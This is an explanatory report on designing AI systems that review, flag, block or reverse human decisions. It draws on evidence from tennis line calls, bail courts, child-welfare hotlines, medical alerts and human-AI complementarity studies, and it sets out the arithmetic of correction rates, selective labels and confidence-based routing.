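# Designing AI review systems that can overrule human decisions

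## What an AI review system is and what it can do to a decision

An AI review system is software that checks a decision a person has made and can flag, block or reverse it. Professional tennis has had one since 2006, when players gained the right to challenge an official's line call and have it checked by a camera system called Hawk-Eye. Hospitals have drug pumps that block doses outside set limits. The US agency that pays disability benefits uses a program that checks its adjudicators' decisions and flags possible errors. In all of these, a person decides first, a machine compares that decision with its own result, and preset rules determine what happens when the two differ.

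Review systems vary widely in how they work. Hawk-Eye reconstructs the path of a ball from six to ten cameras. A drug pump compares a number with a stored limit, which hardly counts as AI but raises the same question of who makes the final decision. Some newer systems pass a clinician's notes to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

In this report, the initial decision is what the person decided before the machine's check took effect, and an override replaces one party's decision with the other's. Writers on hospital software say that a doctor "overrides" an alert by dismissing it, while in tennis the machine overrides the official. An "override rate" can therefore mean two opposite things unless both parties are named.

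### Review, advice and human oversight

In AI review, a person acts first, without seeing the machine's assessment, and the machine can then alter the outcome. Advice comes before the decision, as when a judge sees a risk score before ruling on bail or a radiologist sees the software's reading before writing a report. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, a study of tennis officials, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) place review between advice and full automation, and point out that most experiments on people and algorithms are about advice. Advice affects a decision through the information it carries, but review can affect a decision before the machine has produced anything, because the person knows that a check may follow.

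The border is unclear in practice, since an alert can appear while a doctor is still typing an order. A workable test is whether the person had made and recorded a decision before the machine's output appeared. If so, an evaluator can later compare the initial and final decisions and find out whether the person or the machine was right. Without that record, it is very hard to separate the person's contribution from the machine's.

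In human oversight, the roles are reversed, and a person checks what the machine produces. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms health systems use for such oversight. With a "human in the loop", a member of staff looks at the output and chooses whether to use it. With a "human on the loop", the machine acts and staff check afterwards.

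Even where people are bad at catching a machine's mistakes, we can't infer how well a machine catches theirs, so evidence about oversight does not apply to review. But one workflow can include both. When a doctor is allowed to dismiss an alert, the machine has checked the doctor's decision and the doctor then checks the alert.

### Levels of authority

A review system can have any amount of power over a decision, from none to all of it. In rising order:

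1. In silent logging, the system runs and stores its results, and nobody involved in the decision sees them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that began this way, in "shadow mode", with the software's output hidden from radiologists and clinicians.

2. A dismissible alert tells the person that something may be wrong and leaves the rest to them. Insight, the disability program mentioned above, analyses the text of decisions and gives adjudicators real-time alerts on possible quality problems, which they can fix before the case moves on, according to the inventory of AI uses from SSA (2024), the Social Security Administration.

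3. An alert that the person must acknowledge interrupts the work until they respond, though they may then carry on as before. AI Consult, a language-model tool in the clinics of the Kenyan company Penda Health, has a red signal of this sort, which the clinician must review before proceeding, as *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains.

4. A hard stop is a block that the person cannot pass alone. When a nurse enters a dose beyond a drug pump's hard limit, the nurse has to reprogram the infusion or stop using the safety software, according to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*.

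5. In reversal on request, the initial decision stands unless someone with the right to do so asks for a check. Since the 2026 season a batter, pitcher or catcher in Major League Baseball can challenge a ball-or-strike call under rules that Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* lists.

6. In automatic reversal, the machine changes the decision and nobody has to ask. The nearest example in the literature on review may be the algorithmic screening of people's interventions in prices, which Almog and colleagues cite as a case where a system can block or reverse likely mistakes.

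7. Full automation removes the initial human decision, and with it the thing to review. Wimbledon handed its "out" and "fault" calls to the machine from 2025, as the Associated Press reported in *Wimbledon tennis tournament replaces line judges with AI technology* (2024).

A careful hospital starts with silent logging. It shows how accurate the system is on local cases and how many alerts it would produce. Poursoltan and colleagues stress that it cannot show whether patients would do better, because nobody has yet acted on the output.

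Dismissible alerts and alerts that need acknowledgement are both soft stops, meaning warnings that the person can get past, sometimes only after acknowledging them or giving a reason. Medical usage varies. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires an acknowledgement, and a hard stop can be passed only by taking some significant step, such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a soft stop as one the prescriber can close without making any decision, and a hard stop as anything that demands a response, so a box asking the doctor to tick "yes" would count as a hard stop. The distinction that matters for authority is whether the person can finish the task alone, and a doctor who only has to tick a box still can.

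A system's official level can also be misleading. A drug pump's hard limit works only if the nurse keeps the safety software on, and an alert may have no effect once people stop reading it. Alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because too many of them are unhelpful, is severe in hospitals. Clinicians may dismiss more than 90% of medication alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and they miss some that could have prevented harm. Insight had a milder version of the problem in its early years. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *SSA’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies in Hearing Decisions* recorded complaints from some users that its flags were inaccurate, and recommended that the agency develop measures of whether the program was meeting its goals.

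An AI review system's authority can vary from case to case. Under selective automation, the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. The machine's ruling also need not be final if there is a right of appeal, which lets people ask a person or body to reconsider the ruling or a decision that rests on it. An appeal differs from a challenge, in which someone affected by a person's decision asks the machine to review it. A system can offer either without the other. In baseball, for example, the right to challenge an umpire's call does not give players a right to appeal the machine's ruling.

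### Two kinds of mistake

A person deciding whether to act can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting when one should not, such as treating a healthy patient or stopping a rally for a ball that was in. A false negative is failing to act when one should, such as sending a sick patient home or letting play go on after the ball has landed out. The two errors are seldom equally harmful, but a single accuracy figure counts them equally.

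Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 200 of whom need a specialist. An insurer then installs a review system to query referrals that look unnecessary. The invented figures below are the doctors' decisions before any correction.

| Initial decision | Without review | With review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Referred, and needed it | 160 | 120 |
| Not referred, but needed it (false negative) | 40 | 80 |
| Referred, but did not need it (false positive) | 60 | 20 |
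| Not referred, and did not need it | 740 | 780 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The doctors are right 900 times in both columns, but the share of patients who needed a specialist and did not get one doubles from 20% to 40%. If a missed referral does five times the harm of a needless one, the total harm rises from 260 units to 420. The doctors are as careful and skilled as before, but they have become more reluctant to refer because referrals draw queries.

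It is often impossible to fill in such a table for real decisions. A court learns whether the defendants it released came back for trial, but not whether the ones it detained would have. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are observed.

### What the pair can achieve

A person and a machine achieve augmentation when they do better together than the person alone, and complementarity when they do better together than either alone. Complementarity is much harder to achieve when the machine is already better than the person. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who call complementarity "synergy", pooled experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than the better of the two alone by about a third of a standard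 deviation. The second average uses only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself. These results show that a pair can achieve augmentation without complementarity, but they varied so widely that neither average predicts much about a given review system.

When an AI system reviews yes-or-no decisions, the final answer always matches either the person's or the machine's. The two together can be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity, only if the process tends to pick the right answer when they differ. If the machine checks every case and its answer always prevails, the final decisions are exactly as accurate as the machine alone.

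Deference means accepting a machine's output, whether or not it is right. It does no harm when the machine is correct, and a designer may want more of it. Automation bias is the harmful kind, in which people follow a wrong output or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms of automation bias in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Researchers can measure the first by counting the correct initial judgements that people abandon for a wrong suggestion, a method that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from earlier work on decision support. The second is harder to see and probably matters more for review. When a system checks every decision and usually flags nothing, people may take the lack of a flag as approval.

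### Why the machine's accuracy does not give the gain

Counting the mistakes a review system would have caught in past decisions gives an incomplete estimate of its value, because people may decide differently once they know a machine can overrule them. They may take less care because the system will catch their slips, or more care because being corrected is embarrassing. They may also favour whichever decision is less likely to be reversed. In *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (Kellogg Insight, 2024), David Almog gives the example of a bail judge who might start to release fewer people after an algorithm overturns their decisions to release dangerous defendants. Almog and colleagues found that tennis officials called more of the closest balls in once players could challenge the calls. As a result, the officials wrongly called more balls in and fewer balls out.

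Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. The correction fraction is the share of initial mistakes that the review process ends up correcting. Say that people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the correction fraction is 40%. The fixed-stack estimate is that 60 mistakes will remain. If people relax and make 150 initial mistakes, 90 remain, and three quarters of the expected gain has gone. If they take more care and make 80, only 48 remain. In general,

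remaining mistakes = initial mistakes under review × (1 − correction fraction),

and review reduces mistakes only while initial mistakes stay below their old number divided by (1 − correction fraction), which in this example is about 167. The formula assumes that the machine never turns a right decision into a wrong one. That is a fair approximation for a ball and a line and a poor one for a diagnosis.

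The correction fraction depends on the whole review process, not only on the system's accuracy. Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 millimetres, but in the tennis data, review corrected only about a third of the mistaken "in" calls near the line and about a fifth of the mistaken "out" calls, because a player had to ask for a review. Correcting a mistaken decision may also leave some harm in place, which is called the remedy cost. For example, a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and the players cannot resume it from where it was. In medicine, the remedy cost could be a day's delay in getting the right drug.

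These dependencies give the design choices an order. A designer has to define what counts as a mistake first, because without a standard, a disagreement between the machine and a person doesn't show which of them is wrong. The designer then has to find out whether the machine errs on different cases from the person, since it can't correct mistakes they share. Only then is it worth dividing the cases between them and choosing, for those under review, between an alert that people can dismiss and a check that blocks or reverses their decision. Someone must also have the right to ask for a review, and someone must hear appeals against the result. All of these rules affect how people decide when they know the machine can overrule them, and therefore what is needed to keep them independent, attentive and skilled. A test of whether the system is worth its cost has to run with the rules in place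 and people responding to them.

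## Telling a human mistake from a justified disagreement

A review system that counts every disagreement as a mistake will undo good decisions along with bad ones. If a line judge's call differs from Hawk-Eye's, the line judge is almost certainly wrong, because she had no information about the bounce that the cameras lacked. When a bail judge's decision conflicts with a defendant's risk score, the judge may have misread the risk, but she may also have known something that the score leaves out, or given more weight than its designers did to the harm of jailing someone before trial.

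### What the person knows and the model does not

Private information is what the decision-maker knows and the model lacks. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) opens with a social worker deciding whether to investigate a young couple. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine use and a one-year-old left unsupervised, and the parents' records showed past drug problems. But a visit had found a clean house, a mother one year sober and at home full-time, and a father who was working but said he was using again. A score built from administrative records could reflect the drug history, but it would probably miss the clean house and what the father said.

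In insurance decisions, a case handler who has phoned the patient's doctor may know why an unusual treatment makes sense, but a model given only billing codes lacks that information. Including notes from the call in the model's input would narrow this gap. Before treating a disagreement as human error, a designer should list the information that the person has and the model lacks.

### Selective labels, step by step

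Waiting for the outcome can show whether the human or the AI system was right. For many decisions, this works in only some cases because the decision itself affects which outcomes can be observed, which is known as the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical court with 100 defendants, the judge releases 70 and detains 30. An algorithm that sees only the defendants' records would also release 70, but not quite the same 70. "Trouble" here means missing a court date or being arrested again.

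| Group | People | In trouble if released |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge released, algorithm would release | 60 | 8 |
| Judge released, algorithm would detain | 10 | 6 |
| Judge detained, algorithm would release | 10 | unknown |
| Judge detained, algorithm would detain | 20 | unknown |

The judge's releases led to 14 cases of trouble. The algorithm's would have led to 8, plus any among the ten people the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. That total could be anything from 8 to 18, and the algorithm does better than the judge only if fewer than six of those ten would have got into trouble.

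Using released people with similar records to estimate what the detained people would have done can be misleading, because the judge may have known something that the algorithm's data leave out. If two in ten of the similar released people got into trouble, that rate puts the algorithm's total at 10, and it appears to do much better than the judge. But suppose the judge detained those ten people because she had read about threats to witnesses, and seven of them would have got into trouble. The algorithm's total is then 15, and the judge was right.

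*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) examines ways of filling in such missing outcomes and concludes that all of them depend on assumptions nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that private information makes the problem worse. For certain ways of scoring errors, the data then give only a range, like the 8 to 18 above. Getting a single number requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice of whom to detain was unrelated to how they would have behaved if released.

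Bail is the best-studied example, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive, especially where decisions screen people in or out. For example, an insurer that refuses a treatment never learns whether it would have worked for that patient.

### Using lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases by rota, which partly solves this problem. Suppose a second judge in the invented court gets her cases by the same rota and releases 90 out of 100. The two judges see similar defendants, so her releases include many people whom the stricter judge would have detained, and the court sees how they behave. An analyst can start with her 90, have the algorithm pick the 20 riskiest for detention, and count the trouble among the remaining 70. The outcomes of all 70 are known, so the analyst can compare the count directly with the stricter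 judge's 14.

This works only if the assignment is close to random. It also slightly favors the algorithm, because the lenient judge has already removed the ten people who worried her most, perhaps for reasons that aren't in any database.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made the first strong case for letting a machine correct bail decisions. The study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges as one of several ways to deal with missing outcomes. In one policy simulation, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

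The simulation works only if judges have comparable caseloads and the predicted outcome is the one they are supposed to prevent. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that a judge may care specifically about violent crime or racial inequity. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and that these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

The 2018 results also depend on the court acting on the algorithm's ranking. The effect may be much smaller when judges only receive a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions or on what arrestees did afterwards. The 2018 results are therefore better evidence for letting a machine reverse decisions than for having it advise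 judges, because reversal is closer to the policy that was simulated.

### Judges who depart from the algorithm

A low compliance rate would be good news if judges departed from the algorithm for good reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether they did, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, which they could override for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

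A lenient judge may override a recommendation to detain because she prefers to release more people. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If the defendants a judge released got into more trouble than those the algorithm would have released, the judge was worse than the algorithm at telling who was risky.

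Selective labels also complicated estimating the algorithm's misconduct rate, because misconduct could be observed only among released defendants. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk-score cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate across the judges' range of release rates. These estimates depended heavily on the random assignment of cases to judges. With only simple best-case and worst-case guesses for the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

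An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the mean. About 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released people at random, with a standard error of 14 points. The algorithm was a simple points system, and 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

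The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They didn't override it more or less often than their colleagues, and experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict who they were. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way. They differed in what they did with everything else:

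- The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which says much about risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it.
- The better judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision, and the weaker ones relied more on money bail.
- After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly moved.
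- In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

So some judges used private information well, but most added noise. A machine that reversed every override would have reduced misconduct on average in this city, but it would also have overruled the judges who outperformed it. Exempting those judges would be hard. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

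The setting also favoured the machine. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. The law gave them a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Angelova and colleagues point out that their comparison is harder in sentencing or college admissions, where several aims are legitimate.

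Agreement with a machine also does not show that a decision was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. People may also follow a recommendation because it shields them from blame. That would fit the finding in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

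### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence for letting people use their discretion comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20, using records of past contact with welfare, criminal justice and health services. The staff decide whether to "screen in" a referral (send it for investigation). If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval to screen the referral out.

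The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had followed the displayed score.

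Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all referrals with the mandatory flag for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In a second paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regressions to account for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They confirmed the general pattern but found a slight automation bias where the flag was wrong. They also warned that the fault did not affect referrals at random, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways.

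Several features of the job probably helped. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the underlying records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well, but no one can tell from the data.

The "true" score in this study is the one the algorithm would have produced with the right inputs. The workers therefore showed that they could notice a miscalculated score, but not that their judgment was better than a correctly calculated one. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some evidence about outcomes. Among the referrals that workers screened in from the same score band, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others. But those outcomes are later decisions by social workers, and they exist only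 for investigated families.

This helps reconcile the hotline with the bail court. People can be good at noticing when a machine has the wrong facts and still be worse than the machine at predicting from the right ones. A review system for such decisions should therefore let the person contest its inputs, even if it gives them little room to contest how it calculates its predictions.

A second argument for discretion is fairness. Lee and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues' analysis of the Allegheny hotline, in which workers' judgement narrowed the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Fogliato and colleagues also found smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced. A smaller gap doesn't show that the individual decisions were right, and discretion can also widen disparities. According to Lee and colleagues, judges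 in Kentucky overrode recommended bail terms in favour of harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### When the goal itself is in dispute

Even complete information about outcomes would not settle every disagreement. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Those judges made mistakes if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent reoffending, but if it should also reflect how much blame a young person deserves, they may have been right, and no data on reoffending could show otherwise. *Judging facts, judging norms* identifies the assumption behind many tools of this kind, that a system built to predict facts is suitable for supporting a judgement about what ought to happen.

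Child protection has a similar problem. The Allegheny tool predicts removal from home and repeat referrals, which are decisions made by other people and are related to harm but don't measure it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that workers also have to consider the agency's resources and recent investigations, so a worker can believe the score and still reasonably screen the case out. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

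College admissions may be the hardest case, because a university wants a class that meets several competing aims. Lee and colleagues built two models from slightly different historical data and randomly varied which model's score admissions officers saw on 19,545 applications. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. On average, which score the officers saw made no meaningful difference to admissions. The disagreement between the models matters more for a review system, because if disagreeing with the machine counted as a mistake, whether an officer had made one would often depend on which of two similarly accurate models the university had installed.

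### A test for the designer

Before letting a machine correct a person's decision, a designer can ask whether a third party could tell who was right without relying on either the person's decision or the machine's output, how soon they could tell, and for which cases.

| Decision | Who could say who was right? | How soon? | For which cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line call | Anyone with a separate measurement of the bounce | Almost at once | Every ball |
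| Bail | The court, from attendance and arrest records | By the end of the case | Released defendants only |
| Child-protection referral | An investigator, in part | After an investigation | Mostly families screened in |
| Refused insurance claim | An outside doctor, on medical need | Once the doctor has read the file | Any claim with an adequate file |
| College admission | Nobody, without first agreeing on the goal | Never | None |

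A decision that does well on all three counts is a candidate for automatic reversal. Speed matters because a correction can't prevent harm that has already happened. The last column is the easiest to overlook. In bail cases, the outcome data show releases that went wrong but not needless detentions, so a reviewer that learned only from visible mistakes would keep correcting judges toward detention.

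Where outcomes are missing, expert judgements can sometimes be used instead. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where the choice of treatment determines whether anyone can observe the recovery. It scores the model against real outcomes where they exist, and otherwise against experts' judgements of what would have happened. These judgements are imperfect. In a review system, the experts should see neither the initial decision nor the machine's answer, because they will tend to agree with whichever they see.

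Many judgment calls rest partly on facts that a reviewer can check. For example, a clerk can check the record in minutes to see whether a bail judge overlooked a defendant's previous missed court date, but the record doesn't show whether she was right to release him. An AI review system can fairly block the decision until she has dealt with the missed date, and then leave the release to her.

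## Testing whether person and machine make different mistakes

A machine can only correct mistakes that it doesn't make itself. To find out how many of a person's mistakes the machine shares, a designer needs a sample of cases with the right answer, the person's decision and the machine's output for each. The designer can do this before building a review system, and the result may show that there is no point in building one.

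### The table and the ceiling

The test sorts cases by whether the person was right and whether the machine was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI systems, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The machine was Sonnet, a model from Anthropic.

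| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Person wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Now imagine a perfect referee who picks the right answer whenever either party has it. The referee fails only when both are wrong, so

ceiling = machine accuracy + share of cases where only the person is right,

which here is 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Starting from the person's accuracy and adding the cases where only the machine is right gives the same total. Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity. The most that a combination can gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the two disagreement cells, which here is also 12.7 points.

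The ceiling depends on how often the person and the machine fail on the same questions, as well as on how accurate each is. With a person at 62.5% and a machine at 65.3%, it could range from 65.3%, if the machine was right whenever the person was, to 100%, if they never failed together. If their mistakes were unrelated, people would be right on 62.5% of the machine's errors and the ceiling would be 87%. People were actually right on about 37% of those errors, because questions that were hard for the machine tended to be hard for people too.

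The table also shows that the person and the machine disagreed on 28.2% of questions, and that the machine was right in only 55% of those disagreements. If the machine had automatically reversed every human answer it disagreed with, it would have corrected 15.5 mistakes per 100 questions and introduced 12.7 new ones.

The ceiling applies when the final answer has to be one of the two original answers. People who discuss a problem with a machine can reach a third answer, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. An alert might make a doctor think again and find something that both the doctor and the machine had missed. But if both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, so a system that looks for disagreements will not flag the case.

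### Collecting the figures

The person has to decide before seeing the machine's output, as happens in silent logging. Shi and colleagues also tested people who had help from the AI, and their mistakes looked more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human groups were 36.7% accurate without help and 20.6% accurate when shown three candidate answers with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with this help. This was not a controlled comparison, so the help may not explain the whole difference. A table built from assisted decisions could make a person look redundant even if their independent judgment would be useful.

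The human figures in the table should come from whoever will make the decision in practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, found that individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. Research teams often use the majority vote, but a hospital where one doctor reads each scan should use figures for one doctor.

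A few hundred cases will give a rough answer. If the true opportunity is 10%, a random sample of 200 cases measures it to within about four percentage points, and 1,000 cases to within about two. The designer should then make separate tables for false positives and false negatives, and for the main groups affected. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a gain across all cases can hide a failure in one group. They add that a person and machine together can outperform either one alone and still be bad at the task.

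### Three tables from medicine

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The figures below come from three of those studies. The AI was simulated in the knee study and real in the other two.

| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | Bowel endoscopy |
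|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctor alone | 76.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| AI alone | 80.2% | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Only the doctor right | 14.4% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| Only the AI right | 18.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Ceiling | 94.6% | 95.1% | 87.0% |
| Final decision | 77.3% | 88.2% | 80.2% |

All three had plenty of room for improvement, but the knee radiologists used hardly any of it and did worse than the AI alone. In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were better than those of either the doctors or the AI alone. In those three studies, the doctors were already at least slightly better than the AI.

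Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that doctors in the other four cases were too reluctant to change their minds. The researchers call these cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but in all four studies the doctors rejected correct advice more often than they took it. In the knee study, the AI alone was right in 284 cases, and the radiologists kept their own wrong answer in 238 of them. The radiologist alone was right in 223 cases and gave up the right answer in just 21. This reluctance is a reason to consider giving the machine more authority, but a machine that always prevailed in the knee study would have reversed 223 correct diagnoses while fixing 284 wrong ones.

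### Why routing by confidence failed

A high ceiling is little use without a way to tell who is right in each case. The usual method is selective automation, which routes each case to the machine or the person according to the machine's confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 people answered the same questions.

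The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9%, so perfect routing between them would have reached about 77.8%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

Some simple arithmetic shows what routing needs in order to work:

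gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − machine's accuracy on them).

Routing did work in the Google DeepMind study. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, 50 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed on the verdict. Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Because these sentences made up 14.6% of the total, the 10.8-point lead raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

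Xu and colleagues' figures do not meet that condition. The AI was right on only 37.7% of the questions where it was least confident, so its low confidence was justified, but unaided people did worse, at 28.4%.

Model confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Xu and colleagues found a score of roughly 0.5 on the deception questions, which is no better than a coin toss. When a model is confidently wrong, routing keeps its answer and the person doesn't get a chance to correct it.

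Shi and colleagues studied the problem with stronger models and a wider range of methods, testing 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average outcome was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the machine. Routing improved results for some combinations, but no method did so consistently across tasks. The models' stated confidence carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

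Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy did not solve the problem. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to send to a person. Even a perfect list of the machine's errors would not be enough, because people also got nearly two thirds of those cases wrong. A router also has to predict which cases the person will get right.

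The content of a case may help determine whether to rely on the person or the AI. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at technical threats. When Shi and colleagues routed questions by content, they captured more of the useful human corrections than one of the confidence-based methods did, but they also replaced correct AI answers more often.

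Both studies recruited members of the public online. Specialists might be right on more of the cases that a machine gets wrong, so a hospital or an insurer can't use these figures to estimate how much it would gain from combining human and machine decisions.

### What the older experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main summary of earlier work, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, so a g of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

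| Person and AI together, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So the combinations achieved augmentation on average but not complementarity, and the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments, the AI alone was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging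 when to trust the machine. That would fit the medical studies above.

These results provide little evidence about machines that overrule people, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. If the machine's answer always prevails, the person's answer has no effect, so neither the loss of 0.54 nor the gain of 0.46 can occur.

There are other reasons for caution:

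- The results varied enormously, and the type of task explained part of this. Combinations lost ground on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g of −0.27). On tasks where they created something, the average was positive, though too uncertain to rule out zero.
- The comparison with people alone showed signs of publication bias, meaning that experiments with a positive result may have been more likely to appear in print.
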